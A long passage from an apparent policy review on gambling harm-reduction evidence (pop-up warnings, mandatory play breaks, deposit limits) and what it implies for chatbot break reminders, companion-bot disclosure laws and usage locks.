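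Even among the 139 players who stopped at the longer message, 98 ignored it in at least one other session. The records include when a session ended but not whether the player came back that evening, so the study can't show that anyone gambled less in total. Auer and Griffiths still see value in the message as one tool among several, because it helps a small minority at almost no cost. That is a reasonable argument for including the message, but it gives little support for relying on it.

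### Randomised tests with money at stake

A French trial resembled ordinary gambling more closely than most experiments do. For *Impact of Warning Pop-Up Messages on the Gambling Behavior, Craving, and Cognitions*, Caillon, Grall-Bronnec and colleagues (2021) invited regular online gamblers to a hospital laboratory in Nantes, where they bet on their favourite site with their own money. During the session they saw four pop-ups, which were informative, self-appraising or blank. The blank ones were there to separate the effect of the words from the effect of being interrupted.

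The researchers analysed data from 58 people. At the end of the session, neither message group differed significantly from the blank group in money staked or time spent. Average stakes were €5.19 with informative messages, €13.15 with blank pop-ups and €21.45 with self-appraisal messages, but individuals varied so much that these gaps could easily be due to chance. A trial this small could also have missed a modest benefit.

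Fifteen days later, sports and horse-race bettors who had seen the self-appraisal messages had spent less time gambling than those who had seen blank ones. This was one favourable result among many comparisons, and the same bettors had come to expect more from gambling. The informative messages weakened at-risk players' belief that they could control outcomes, again without a measurable drop in money staked.

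Of the participants who saw a message with words, 83% said it had little or no effect on their gambling, and 53.6% found the pop-ups disturbing. Among at-risk gamblers, the figures were 94% and 68.7%. Some participants said the messages reminded them of pop-up adverts. Most still thought such messages could protect players, so people's approval of messages in a survey is weak evidence that they will respond to one themselves. The trial excluded people with the most severe gambling problems for ethical reasons, so its results don't cover the group that most needs help.

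Larger British experiments tested the industry's own slogans. From 2014 to 2021, operators mainly used "when the fun stops, stop". Newall (2020) reported three experiments in which versions of this slogan did not reduce gambling while people were looking at them. The strongest effect in each experiment was an increase in gambling, although only one of these effects was statistically credible.

Most of the industry then switched to the slogan "take time to think". In *Evaluation of the “take time to think” safer gambling message*, Newall, Hayes and colleagues gave British online gamblers a £5 bonus that they could keep or bet on roulette. One group saw no message, another saw the slogan on screen throughout, and a third saw it throughout and also had to close a pop-up showing it before playing. The researchers analysed data from 2,278 people.

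The experiment found no credible effect on the proportion of money bet, the speed of play, the number of spins or requests for help information. Both message groups bet about two percentage points less of their money than the control group, but the experiment could reliably detect only differences of around six points or more. Those who saw the pop-up took about half a second longer between spins, also too small a difference to distinguish from chance. A similar roulette experiment found an effect when researchers slowed the game itself, so the method can detect changes in behaviour.

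These results rule out a large immediate effect of that slogan, at least for people betting a small bonus. They are weaker evidence about the effects of repeated exposure, or of messages that give players information about their own gambling.

### Messages that increased gambling

A few experiments suggest that a badly chosen message can do harm. In *Exploring the Effectiveness of an Intelligent Messages Framework for Developing Warning Messages* (Armstrong, Donaldson and colleagues, 2018), 172 people played a simulated slot machine that produced only losses after the twentieth spin. After the twenty-first spin, each person saw either one of nine messages about betting speed or a neutral pop-up.

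The harshest message told players that they were playing faster than most people and at speeds similar to most problem gamblers. Women who saw it bet faster, played longer and lost more than women who saw other messages, while men who saw it slowed down compared with most other groups. The experiment had 90 women across ten conditions, or about nine per condition, so the pattern could well be due to chance. Bjørseth and colleagues could not get the data they needed to include this experiment, so their average leaves out one of the clearest reports of a message backfiring.

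Riley and colleagues describe another experiment in which self-appraisal messages slowed betting during a losing streak but not during a winning one. Average stakes and overall betting intensity rose after the message in both cases. But the researchers compared the same players before and after the message, without a separate control group, so stakes might have risen anyway as the session went on.

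The "take time to think" experiment also found a hint of backfire. Among people who bet some but not all of their money, the link between problem gambling scores and the proportion bet was stronger in the pop-up group. This was the only credible result among six such tests, and Newall and colleagues don't consider it strong evidence. The reports of backfire are too weak to show that reminders usually do harm, but they are a good reason to test a message on the people it is meant for before showing it to everyone.

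Researchers can't yet say when in a session a message works best, either. Unlike the experiment with self-appraisal messages, another study in Riley and colleagues' review found that warnings reduced the number of spins when players were winning but not when they were losing.

### Better wording

In *Evaluating the effectiveness of responsible gambling messages*, Gaudett, Pellizzari and colleagues (2025) reviewed 20 studies and concluded that players prefer self-appraisal messages to informative ones, and that self-appraisal messages do more to promote safer gambling. They recommend pop-ups over fixed signs, and messages matched to the player's level of risk, such as quizzes for low-risk players and helplines for high-risk players.

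The French trial only partly fits this conclusion. In the self-appraisal group, 77% could recall at least one message, compared with 35% in the informative group, but it was the informative messages that changed a false belief. The review's advice is best read as a guide to choosing between messages, since the better one may still achieve very little.

Some tests of wording measure only what people say they will do. The Behavioural Insights Team (BIT, 2025) randomly assigned 4,532 British adults to see a simulated gambling site with no message or with one of three safer gambling messages, then asked whether they intended to take protective action. The participants were betting hypothetical money, and an intention to set a limit may not lead to a lower net loss.

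Personalised spending messages have a stronger rationale because they tell players something they may not know. In one study that Riley and colleagues review, casual gamblers playing simulated roulette cut their betting more after messages about their own spending than after generic ones. In another, slot machine players estimated their spending in a quiz and then saw the true figure. Their estimates became more accurate, but they didn't spend less or stop sooner. Accurate information seems to help some players, perhaps mainly those who would be unhappy to learn the total.

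The information can also be about the game itself. In one study, researchers told players that after a set time they could no longer win the jackpot, and those players slowed down. This message differs from an ordinary reminder because the jackpot really was no longer available.

### Break reminders in chatbots

OpenAI added break reminders to ChatGPT in August 2025. They appear during long sessions, and users can close them and continue. The nearest gambling equivalent is the simple message shown after 1,000 games, which ended about 1% of long sessions.

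People might respond to reminders more often when using chatbots than when gambling. Someone who stops chatting doesn't give up a chance to win back money, and a person who has drifted from work into idle questions may welcome a stopping point. But the response could also be lower, because a user who came for company still lacks it after closing the app, and people used to dismissing adverts and cookie notices may dismiss reminders too. Chatbot conversations are also easy to resume, so a company that measured only how many sessions ended at the reminder could mistake a ten-minute break for a change in habits.

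The timing of a reminder matters as much as its wording. Galipeau and colleagues describe a Canadian study in which a reminder after 30 minutes reached more gamblers than one after an hour, but did not reduce gambling any more than the later one did. Most people never see a late reminder, but showing it earlier mostly interrupts people who aren't having difficulty.

Continuous time is a particularly weak trigger for chatbot reminders. Some of the Reddit users in Shen and colleagues' study opened more conversations instead of staying longer in one. Twenty short visits during a working day could be more disruptive than one long evening session, but none would trigger a reminder based on session length. A reminder based on total time over a day or a week would catch this pattern, but it would also flag people who use a general assistant for their jobs.

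The gambling results suggest making the message specific to the person. A chatbot could remind users of a bedtime they had chosen, much like the notices about preset limits that did well in laboratories. It could also ask users directly about harm, such as whether the conversation is keeping them from sleep, since hours alone do not show whether use is compulsive. Comparisons with other users need more care. A lonely person who learns that hardly anyone talks to a chatbot this much may feel ashamed and turn to the chatbot for comfort.

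### Laws that require disclosures

Legislators have concentrated on a different message, telling users that they are talking to a machine. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reports that twelve American states had passed laws on companion chatbots by September 2026. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii are in force. Those in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027.

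All twelve laws require providers to tell users clearly and conspicuously that they are communicating with AI. Some require this only at the start of a conversation, while others require repeated or constant notices during long ones. Several set stricter rules for minors. Washington's law is the strictest because it also requires providers to stop their chatbots from expressly claiming to be human to users of any age, while several other states apply that rule only to minors.

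The laws differ in which products they cover. Most apply to chatbots that seem human and keep up a relationship over several conversations. Those in Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska cover any chatbot that simulates human conversation. All the laws except Hawaii's exempt chatbots used for business purposes or other narrow functions. A general assistant that someone uses as a friend may therefore be covered in one state but not in another.

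Other disclosure rules have a gap for AI companions. In *Why Simple Bot Transparency Won’t Protect Users From AI Companions*, Frei and Sparzynski (2025) point out that the European Union's AI Act requires no notice when a reasonable person would find it obvious that they are dealing with AI. Maine's law similarly applies where a reasonable consumer might otherwise be deceived. Someone who designs a custom companion knows it is artificial, so these rules may not apply to some of the most attached users.

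### The dispute over "not human" reminders

These notices are most justified where people might be deceived. A child may not understand what a chatbot is, and a persona that claims to be a person can mislead an adult. A short notice is an easy way to correct this, and users have a right to know what they are talking to whether or not it changes their habits.

Reminding users that a chatbot is artificial is less promising as a remedy for compulsive use. Frei and Sparzynski cite the ELIZA effect, first observed in 1966, in which people attribute emotions and empathy to a computer program even when they know what it is. Some users grieve when a software update changes their companion's personality. If these users already know that the companion is artificial, telling them again corrects no false belief. In the gambling experiments, even messages that did correct false beliefs often left behaviour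 unchanged.

Frei and Sparzynski go further and argue that disclosure can backfire. Knowing that a system is artificial can increase people's trust and lead them to reveal more about themselves, especially if they are socially anxious. They also cite studies in which chatbots seemed more relatable and less unsettling when they were open about being machines. This is plausible, because a machine won't gossip about or judge the person confiding in it.

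However, their article is an opinion piece, and it describes effects on trust and openness rather than on compulsive use. Confiding in a chatbot may sometimes help. Knowing from the start that a chatbot is artificial is also different from reading a notice about it in the middle of an emotional conversation. The argument gives legislators reason not to assume these reminders are harmless, but it does not establish that they make compulsive use worse.

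There are two main proposals for improving the notices. A North Carolina bill would require companion chatbots to disclose that they are statistical models without feelings, and users to acknowledge this before consenting. Frei and Sparzynski suggest that lawmakers consider requiring periodic reminders only during emotional or intimate conversations, instead of on fixed schedules like those in New York's law and California's SB 243.

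That change would spare people the notice when they are asking for a recipe or debugging code, but would show it to users when they are most vulnerable. Someone who has just described a bereavement might feel rebuffed, or might find the notice a useful prompt to call a friend. A trial could test these possibilities by randomly assigning users to see the notice, a neutral interruption or nothing, and then asking about their sleep, mood and contact with other people over the following weeks.

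## Breaks the user cannot skip

An enforced break stops a player from betting for a fixed time, whereas a reminder can be dismissed in a second. The break usually starts after a set amount of continuous play, such as an hour, and usually shows a countdown until the player can bet again.

There is little research on enforced breaks. Riley and colleagues found only four studies of them, and none of the six categories of measure in ISD's review covers them. Most of what researchers know comes from one large Norwegian experiment.

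### Cooling down or craving more

Supporters of forced breaks expect them to cool players down. If they are right, players should stay away for longer after a longer break, and perhaps bet less when they return.

The rival prediction is that a break increases craving, because the player feels driven to complete the interrupted habit. *Breaks in Play* (Blaszczynski, Cowley and colleagues, 2015) bases this prediction partly on a 1980 theory by McConaghy. If it is right, longer breaks should make players more eager to resume.

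Breaks can also make money. In the mobile game Candy Crush, players who run out of lives must wait several minutes or pay for more. Blaszczynski and colleagues cite a news article that attributed the game's profits partly to these breaks. This suggests that waiting doesn't reliably cool people down, since few would pay to skip it if it did.

### The Norsk Tipping experiment

Norsk Tipping, Norway's state gambling operator, imposed a 90-second break after about 60 minutes of continuous online play. A pop-up showed players how long they had been playing and counted down the seconds. They could not get around the break by opening another session.

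From 17 April to 21 May 2020, researchers randomly assigned players to the existing 90-second break, the same break with a logout button, or a break of 5 or 15 minutes with the button. They assigned about 60% of players to the existing break, partly because of concerns about customer satisfaction.

Two papers report the results. Hopfgartner, Auer and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Mandatory Play Breaks on Subsequent Gambling Behavior*, analysed 156,989 breaks among 21,129 players during the experiment. Hopfgartner, Auer and colleagues (2023), in *Cooling Off and the Effects of Mandatory Breaks in Online Gambling*, compared the behaviour of 23,234 players before, during and after the experiment, using data from March to July.

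The main outcome was the time until the next session, counted from the end of the lock to the player's next bet. The figures below, from the first paper, therefore do not include the length of the lock.

| Break | Median time until next session | Fastest quarter returned within | Slowest quarter stayed away at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 seconds, no logout button | 0.5 minutes | 0.1 minutes | 2.2 minutes |
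| 90 seconds | 0.6 minutes | 0.1 minutes | 3.0 minutes |
| 90 seconds, hidden countdown | 1.0 minutes | 0.2 minutes | 4.0 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 1.6 minutes | 0.4 minutes | 9.1 minutes |
| 15 minutes | 6.5 minutes | 1.2 minutes | 39.9 minutes |

The 15-minute break kept players away even after it ended, and this extra time away was longer than after the shorter breaks. But after a quarter of the 15-minute breaks, players were betting again within 1.2 minutes, so they had probably waited by the screen. After another quarter, they stayed away for at least 40 more minutes.

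A long break may work partly because it gives people time to start doing something else, even if their excitement doesn't fade. The hidden countdown fits this explanation, because players who don't know when the lock will open can't return at that exact moment. It increased the time until the next session by 66%, although players would probably learn how long the break lasts eventually. The same pop-up also showed players their wins and losses for the day, but this information made no significant difference to return times in the other groups.

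These medians are calculated across breaks, not players. A quarter of the players had only one break, while one had 306, so the figures mostly describe frequent players.

### Large percentages from a small baseline

In the second paper, Hopfgartner and colleagues examined whether longer breaks affected impatient players differently. They kept the 12,510 players who had at least one break before the experiment and another during it. They split these players in half by how soon they had typically resumed play before the experiment, calling the faster half "hurried" and the slower half "unhurried".

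The researchers used a method called difference-in-differences, which compares the change in one group with the change in a control group over the same period. This removes seasonal changes that would have happened anyway. Their model, which they ran separately for each half, was:

log(T) = β₀ + β₁ × period + β₂ × group + β₃ × (period × group)

T is a player's median time until the next session. β₁ is the change over time in the control group, β₂ is any difference between the groups before the experiment, and β₃ is the additional change in the group with the new break. Because the model uses logarithms, e^β₃ − 1 gives the effect as a proportion.

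Suppose the time rose from 60 to 66 seconds in the control group and from 60 to 660 seconds in the 15-minute group. The 15-minute group's final time is ten times the 66 seconds expected from the control group's change, or 900% higher.

Players selected for returning quickly would tend to slow down later anyway. The method also accounts for this, because the hurried players in the control group would tend to slow down too.

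With 15-minute breaks, the time until the next session rose by 1,863% among hurried players and 966% among unhurried players. These percentages look enormous because the starting times were so short. Applying them to the medians before the experiment gives a rough idea of the times involved:

| | Hurried players | Unhurried players |
|---|---|---|
| Before the experiment | 10 seconds | 1.4 minutes |
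| With 5-minute breaks | 48 seconds (+368%) | 4.8 minutes (+241%) |
| With 15-minute breaks | 3.3 minutes (+1,863%) | 14.9 minutes (+966%) |

The percentage was larger for hurried players, but unhurried players gained far more time away. A hurried player typically resumed playing about three minutes after a 15-minute lock ended.

The researchers expected hurried players to be especially eager to resume after a long break, but these players waited longer, which is still evidence against the craving prediction. However, the study did not measure craving, and hurried players were not necessarily problem gamblers. They had more breaks than unhurried players, but their median stakes in the hour before a break were lower, at 935 kroner compared with 1,165.

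### The logout button

Players who logged out during a break generally stayed away the longest, and those who waited returned the soonest. More players logged out when the break was longer. Logging out did not necessarily keep players away. This is another selection effect, because someone who has already decided to stop is more likely to log out.

The fair comparison is between the two randomly assigned groups with 90-second breaks, which differed only in the button. Hopfgartner and colleagues estimated that the button raised the time until the next session by 24%. The median rose by about six seconds, from 0.5 to 0.6 minutes.

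The button may matter more during a long break, when more people want to leave. But every player with a 5- or 15-minute break had the button, so the experiment can't separate its effect from the effect of the extra time. It is worth including because it takes little work to add and gives people an easy way to act on a decision to stop.

### Stakes, lasting effects and retention

The length of the break did not affect how much players bet after they returned. In every group, the median stake was roughly 17% to 23% lower in the hour after the break than in the hour before it. Regression to the mean probably explains the drop, since breaks interrupt unusually intense sessions. Contrary to the craving prediction, players did not bet more when they returned, but the breaks probably didn't make them more cautious either.

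Players with longer breaks stopped for the day more often, which should have reduced their losses unless they gambled more later. The researchers did not measure total losses over the month. Breaks were most common on 1 May, when monthly loss limits reset, because some heavy players reach their limit early in the month. For them, a break may only spread the same losses over more hours.

Most of the effect disappeared when the 90-second break returned. Only players who had received more than nine 15-minute breaks still waited significantly longer than before. The increase was 66% among hurried players and 60% among unhurried ones, or about seven seconds and 50 seconds based on the earlier medians. Hopfgartner and colleagues suggest that a month was too short for new habits to form. So far, the evidence supports breaks as a restriction that works while in force, rather than as training in self-control.

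About 97% of players in every group placed at least one bet after the experiment. The researchers took this as a sign that players accepted the longer breaks. It should reassure an operator that a 15-minute lock won't drive customers away, but it is little evidence of whether players gambled elsewhere during the lock, because someone who bet on a foreign site could still count as retained. Norsk Tipping also has a legal monopoly on online casino games in Norway, so a company with many licensed competitors might lose more customers.

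Norsk Tipping later raised the break in its online casino games from 90 seconds to 15 minutes. Sletten (2021), in *Ekstra ansvarlighetstiltak forlenges*, reports that the operator introduced this as a temporary measure for December and January, then extended it to the end of March. It lowered loss limits at the same time, so the effect of the longer break cannot be separated from that of the lower limits. A draft of the Norwegian Ministry of Culture's *Regulations relating to gambling games* (2022) requires a 15-minute break after an hour of online casino play, but only a five-minute break on gambling terminals.

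### Two studies with weaker comparisons

An earlier study, *The effects of a mandatory play break on subsequent gambling* (Auer, Hopfgartner and Griffiths, 2019), found that Norsk Tipping's 90-second break had no significant effect on the stakes or length of the next session. It examined 218,523 sessions by 7,190 people on video lottery terminals, matching sessions that the break had interrupted with similar sessions that players had ended themselves shortly before the hour.

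Players spent more in the 24 hours after an interrupted session, but the researchers thought this was because heavier gamblers were more likely to play for the hour that triggered the break. Later papers by the same team say the study found higher stakes and longer sessions straight after the break, which contradicts the study's abstract. The study is therefore poor evidence that breaks backfire.

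The British study, *The Effect of a Mandatory Play Break on Subsequent Gambling Behavior* (Auer and Griffiths, 2022), tested a much longer break with a different trigger. In August 2021, the operator Skillonnet began locking customers out for 60 minutes after their tenth deposit in a calendar day. Auer and Griffiths compared the 27 days before the change with the 27 days after it. The 2,021 players in the data reached ten deposits in a day 2,994 times.

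The share who deposited again that day fell from 73% to 32%, and the share who placed another bet fell from 99.9% to 55%. These falls overstate the effect, because the researchers did not exclude the first 60 minutes after the tenth deposit in the earlier period. Someone who made an eleventh deposit ten minutes after the tenth and then went to bed counted as continuing before the change, but the lock later made that deposit impossible. A fairer comparison would ignore that hour in both periods.

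Counting by calendar day causes another problem. If a player made the tenth deposit at 11:30 pm, the lock lasted past midnight, so the player automatically counted as having stopped for the day.

The next day, 59% of players deposited, compared with 58% before the change, and the share who bet rose from 66% to 71%. One possible reason is that the lock began with the tenth deposit, so some players still had that money in their accounts. About three weeks later, the deposits, bets and session length of players locked out in the first week were no different from those of similar players before the change.

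The paper is also inconsistent about whether the break drove customers away. The results section reports that 48.9% of players were still betting at the end of the period with the break and 41.2% at the end of the period without it, but the discussion reverses these figures.

In the British study, 36% of the players who had lost the most before the lock deposited again that day, compared with 39% of those who were ahead. This is some evidence that the lock did not mainly drive losing players to chase their losses, although some of them may not have deposited because they had run out of money.

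### Cravings in the laboratory

The best-known evidence for the craving prediction comes from Blaszczynski and colleagues. They asked 141 university students to play simulated blackjack for 15 minutes, with $40 prizes for the two highest scorers. They then randomly assigned the students to no break, a 3-minute break or an 8-minute break. Students read about Leonardo da Vinci during the breaks.

Craving to continue averaged 30.1 on a 100-point scale after the short break and 38.8 after the long one. The paper gives 2.4 for students without a break, but this is probably a misprint, because its statistical tests imply about 20. Irritation at the interruption accounted for about 60% of the breaks' effect on craving. The breaks did not reduce dissociation, which they are supposed to interrupt.

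This experiment is good evidence that an unwanted break can annoy people, but weak evidence that breaks increase gambling. The students had not chosen to gamble, risked none of their own money and had to stay for the rest of the experiment, and some were apparently bored. By the end of the second round, the break groups were no keener to continue than the others. People annoyed by a break can still leave before it ends, and in Norway, where players could leave, longer breaks led to later returns.

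Two other laboratory studies found at most small benefits. In *Effect of within-session breaks in play on responsible gambling behaviour*, a three-minute break did not significantly affect how long people kept gambling, but it slowed their betting during a run of losses. A three-minute task that required participants to hold back responses slowed betting more.

In *Do breaks in online gambling affect neuropsychological arousal* (2024), Schwarzkopf, Bickl and colleagues used a wristband to measure skin conductivity and temperature in 28 people playing a simulated slot machine. The band's software classified about 45% of readings as calm attention both before and after a five-minute break. All 28 resumed play, but the study required them to play for at least five more minutes. It had no group without a break and excluded people with gambling problems.

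Blaszczynski and colleagues argue that a break needs a message that prompts players to reflect. The spending information in the Norwegian experiment added nothing, but it did not prompt players to assess themselves. A planned virtual reality trial, *SAFESLOT*, should provide a better test by comparing uninterrupted play, plain breaks, and breaks with questions about craving and the chance of winning.

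### Length, trigger and an easy exit

Before the Norwegian experiment, Griffiths recommended breaks of at least five minutes after an hour's play. The experiment's results suggest that five minutes is too short. One of the 19 German gamblers in Quack's (2026) focus groups said of a five-minute lock that "you just go to the toilet or grab something to eat". Fifteen minutes worked better, but no study has established the best length. The British break lasted an hour, but it had a different trigger and a weak comparison, so it is impossible to tell whether it worked better than fifteen minutes.

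The trigger determines who has to wait. A break after an hour of play affects anyone who enjoys a long session, while ten deposits in a day is a more specific sign of trouble. The deposit trigger inconveniences fewer people, which makes a longer lock easier to justify, but it takes effect only after the customer has already paid in ten times.

Continuous use would be as poor a trigger for a chatbot lock as it is for a chatbot reminder. Use past a bedtime the user had chosen would be a better sign of lost control. A 15-minute lock at that point might only keep the person awake waiting for it to end, so a lock until morning would make more sense. The draft Norwegian regulations would similarly let operators offer gambling only between 7 am and 1 am.

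An easy exit would also be simple to copy. The lock screen could save the conversation and offer a button to finish for the day. The company should not send a notification when the lock ends, because that would draw back people who had found something else to do.

### Locking someone out of a conversation

None of these experiments involved chatbots. A lock on a chatbot could cause harm that a lock on a slot machine could not, because a user's safety may depend on continuing the conversation. Someone describing suicidal thoughts at 3 am may have nobody else to talk to, and a sudden lock could feel like abandonment. Hiding the countdown, which helped slightly in Norway, could make this worse.

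At a minimum, the lock screen should help the user reach a human crisis service. The company could also postpone the lock when a user seems distressed. However, the users who depend most on a chatbot for comfort might then rarely get a break, and some would learn what to write to avoid one. A partial lock might work better. For example, the chatbot could stop romantic roleplay but still respond to someone in danger.

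A gambler who has to stop loses only momentum, but someone working with a general assistant may lose their train of thought or miss a deadline. They would have good reason to be irritated and could easily switch to a competitor. A ten-minute warning and permission to finish the current task would help, but anyone could claim to be finishing a task. Mandatory breaks are therefore easier to justify for companion chatbots, or during hours that users have chosen themselves, than for general assistants as a whole.

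### Usage quotas as accidental breaks

Some chatbot users in effect already face enforced breaks, because many chatbot companies limit how much people can use their products within a few hours or a day, mainly to ration computing power. Users who reach the limit may have to wait for hours, much longer than the Norwegian players did.

Chatbot usage limits are triggered by computing costs rather than signs of harm. Someone working on long documents may reach a quota quickly, while someone exchanging short messages with a companion chatbot all evening may never reach it. Some services switch users to a less capable model when they reach the limit, so they can keep chatting without a break. Others let users pay to continue, as Candy Crush does, and people who feel unable to stop may be the most willing to pay.

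Quotas would nevertheless make it easy to test breaks on chatbots. A company could randomly vary the length of the wait, or remove some users' option to pay to skip it, and compare users' total use over the following months. It would need to ask users about their sleep and mood, as in any chatbot trial, and also about their use of other chatbots, since someone who spent the wait on a competitor's companion would otherwise be counted as a success.

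## Limits that users set for themselves

Unlike an enforced break, a voluntary limit restricts only people who choose it. Most research on voluntary limits concerns deposit limits.

### How a deposit limit works

Paf, a publicly governed gambling operator from Finland's Åland Islands, offered a typical deposit limit in 2016. Suppose a customer sets a weekly limit of €50, then pays in €30 on Monday and €20 on Wednesday. When she tries to pay in another €10 on Friday, the site declines the payment and shows a link for changing the limit. She can lower the limit immediately but must wait seven days to raise or remove it.

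Without that delay, the limit would be little more than a reminder. The length of the delay varies widely between operators. The British betting company bet365 made customers wait 24 hours and then confirm that they still wanted the increase. That is long enough for an evening's excitement to fade, but someone on a losing streak may still be trying to win back losses the next day. None of the gambling trials below compared delays of different lengths, so the best length is unknown.

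A deposit limit does not cap betting itself. The customer can still bet her winnings and any money already in her account.

### The Finnish trial

*Deposit Limit Prompt in Online Gambling for Reducing Gambling Intensity* (Ivanova, Magnusson and Carlbring, 2019) tested whether prompting new Paf customers to set a deposit limit would reduce their losses. A computer randomly assigned each customer to one of four groups. Three groups saw a prompt, one during registration, one just before the first deposit and one just after it. Customers in these groups could enter any amount or decline. The fourth saw no prompt but could find the same tool under a "Safe gaming tools" tab.

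For 90 days after registration, the researchers followed 4,328 customers who mainly played online slots. Paf kept the actual sums confidential, so the last row shows losses on a scale where 100 is the median for the whole sample.

| | No prompt | At registration | Before first deposit | After first deposit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 1,065 | 1,098 | 1,110 | 1,055 |
| Set a limit | 6.5% | 45.0% | 38.8% | 21.9% |
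| Limit-setters who reached their limit | 74% | 47% | 53% | 61% |
| Limit-setters who raised or removed it | 40.6% | 31.4% | 29.2% | 39.0% |
| Customers who lost money overall | 79.2% | 79.1% | 80.5% | 77.5% |
| Median net loss among those who lost | 193 | 196 | 180 | 180 |

The prompts led many more people to set limits, especially at registration, but did not measurably reduce losses. The odds of losing money were about the same with and without a prompt (odds ratio 1.0, p = 0.921). Among customers who lost money, those who were prompted lost about 8% less, but the difference was not significant (B = −0.08, p = 0.291; 95% confidence interval from 20% less to 7% more). These percentages assume that B, a difference in logarithms, uses natural logarithms.

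The result was similar for the most active tenth of customers, who have the most to gain from a limit. But each group had only about 100 of them, and the interval runs from losses 30% lower to 56% higher, so the trial doesn't show whether prompts help or harm heavy gamblers.

Many other customers had little money to save by setting a limit because they stopped after a few days of gambling. About a quarter never gambled again after their first day, and the median customer gambled on only three days.

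Ivanova and colleagues suggest that the customers who most needed a limit declined to set one, chose one that was too high, or later raised or removed it. The typical weekly limit was €40 to €50, but some customers chose €500 or more. The researchers concluded that operators should not market voluntary, easily changed limits as a way to reduce harm until better evidence exists.

After registering their plans, the researchers changed their main measure from theoretical loss to net loss and decided to focus on slot players. These changes make the trial somewhat less rigorous than a fully pre-planned one. A grant from Paf funded Ivanova's doctoral position, but the findings were not favorable to Paf's tool.

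### How the same limit can look harmful or helpful

The Finnish data also show that comparing people who set limits with people who don't is misleading, because it can suggest that limits encourage gambling. In the group without a prompt, customers who set a limit and kept it typically lost about 2.8 times as much as customers who set none.

In two of the prompted groups, however, customers who kept their limits lost less than non-setters, by about a third in the registration group and by 44% in the group prompted before the first deposit. There was no clear difference in the group prompted after the first deposit.

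This is likely because different people set limits in each case. Without a prompt, customers had to look for the tool themselves, and they probably did so because they were already losing heavily. A prompt at registration also reached cautious people who were happy to set a low limit and would never have spent much.

The figures for prompted customers also leave out everyone who raised or removed a limit, and those people lost far more than customers who did not set one. In the registration group, their higher losses roughly cancelled out the lower losses of the people who kept their limits. Counting only the people who kept their limits therefore makes setting a limit look more effective than it is.

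Neither comparison shows how a limit affects the person who sets it. The randomised comparison is fair, but it tests the prompt rather than the limit. Prompts led about 29 more customers in every 100 to set a limit. If any effect came entirely from those people, the main result is compatible with limits cutting their losses by about 55% or raising them by about 27%. Ivanova and colleagues point out that a direct test would have to randomly assign people to limits of a fixed size.

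### The Australian trial

Heirene and Gainsbury (2021), in *Encouraging and evaluating limit-setting among on-line gamblers*, reached a more hopeful conclusion. They studied regular customers of four Australian betting sites who had previously declined to set a limit. The sites randomly assigned them to receive no message or one of three messages about deposit limits, by email or inside their accounts.

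Of the 22,743 customers who were sent messages, 161 (0.71%) set a limit within five days, compared with three of the 3,817 controls (0.08%). The type of message made no clear difference, whether it described the tool, mentioned its popularity or promoted its personal benefits. The messages increased limit-setting roughly ninefold, but more than 99% of recipients still had no limit.

Heirene and Gainsbury compared the gambling of 153 limit-setters with that of 153 randomly chosen non-setters over the 90 days before and after. Limit-setters who had previously gambled at low or middle levels cut their net losses and average wagers more than non-setters did. There was no significant difference among the heaviest gamblers, but the researchers had few heavy-spending non-setters for comparison, so they could have missed one.

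This comparison was not randomised, so a selection effect could explain the result. The people who set limits may already have decided to gamble less, and might have cut down without a limit.

The size of the gap is another reason for caution. Among customers who had lost around A$154 in the earlier period, limit-setters' results improved by about A$323 more than non-setters' did, yet quitting entirely would have saved them only about A$154. The figures are approximate because the method pools customers with roughly similar losses, but part of the gap probably came from non-setters losing more than before or from limit-setters having lucky wins.

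The Finnish and Australian results can both be right because the studies tested different things. The Finnish trial tested whether prompting new customers lowers their average losses, while the Australian comparison tested whether regular gamblers who choose a limit then gamble less. Prompts could fail to lower average losses because most people ignore them or don't need them, even if limits help the few who want to cut down. Or limits may do nothing in either country, and the Australians may have gambled less because they had decided to.

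Heirene and Gainsbury also note that their study measured how each customer's losses changed, while the Finnish researchers could only compare losses after registration because new customers had no earlier record. Neither study had data on gambling elsewhere. Responsible Wagering Australia, an industry body, partly funded the Australian trial but had no role in its analysis.

### Suggested amounts and written commitments

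A better form might help customers who choose limits that are too high. In a 2020 trial, the Behavioural Insights Team invited 45,000 bet365 customers who had not set a limit to do so. The usual form had a menu of amounts up to £100,000. The researchers compared it with a menu that stopped at £250 and with an empty box where customers typed their own figure. They suspected that large suggested amounts act as an anchor, a number that influences a decision even when it is irrelevant.

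Both new versions cut the average chosen limit by about 45%. The raw averages are misleading because a few customers with the old menu chose enormous limits, which raised that group's average to £1,601 a day. The median customer chose the equivalent of £100 a week from the old menu and £50 a week with the empty box.

Lower limits did not clearly lead to lower spending. Limit-setters deposited an estimated 4% less over 30 days with the shorter menu and 18% less with the empty box, but neither difference was statistically significant. Only 1,731 people set a limit, so the trial could have missed a useful effect. Many of the lower limits may also have been too high to restrict spending. Limit-setters with the old menu deposited about £446 a month on average, and cutting a limit from £5,000 to £2,000 a month would not restrict someone who deposits that much.

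The empty box is still a sensible choice. It costs almost nothing and lets customers choose any limit, and the operator has no good reason to suggest £100,000. But a regulator should not treat lower limits as evidence that customers are gambling less.

A second trial at bet365, described in the Behavioural Insights Team's *Safer gambling tools* (2021), tested commitment devices, which discourage people from breaking their own intentions. One group could write down advice for someone else setting a limit. Another could choose a reason for setting their own, such as sticking to a budget. The company would later text their words back to them, and show the words again if they tried to exceed or change the limit.

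These additions made customers less likely to set a limit. Among the 23,592 customers invited, 4.4% of those given the ordinary form set one, compared with 3.6% of those asked for advice and 2.9% of those asked for a reason. Average deposits were about the same in all three groups. The researchers think that the extra reading and choices may have been a nuisance, that thinking about their motives may have upset some customers, and that others may not have wanted the text messages.

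The devices were optional, and only about a third of the limit-setters in these two groups used them. In the advice group, 36 of 282 wrote any advice, while in the other group 145 of 231 chose a reason. The trial is good evidence against adding these steps to a sign-up form, but it can't show whether a commitment helps someone who willingly makes one. The devices were also mild, since customers faced no penalty for breaking the commitment.

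### Messages from a bank

A bank can limit spending across many gambling companies at once, which should make people less likely to get around a limit by switching companies. In a trial published in 2026, the Behavioural Insights Team worked with Danske Bank to promote two free tools, a monthly spending limit and a block on gambling payments. The trial included 9,701 customers who had recently spent more than £150 net on gambling in a month. One group received a message about the tools, another was asked in a message how much they thought they spent on gambling, and a third received no message.

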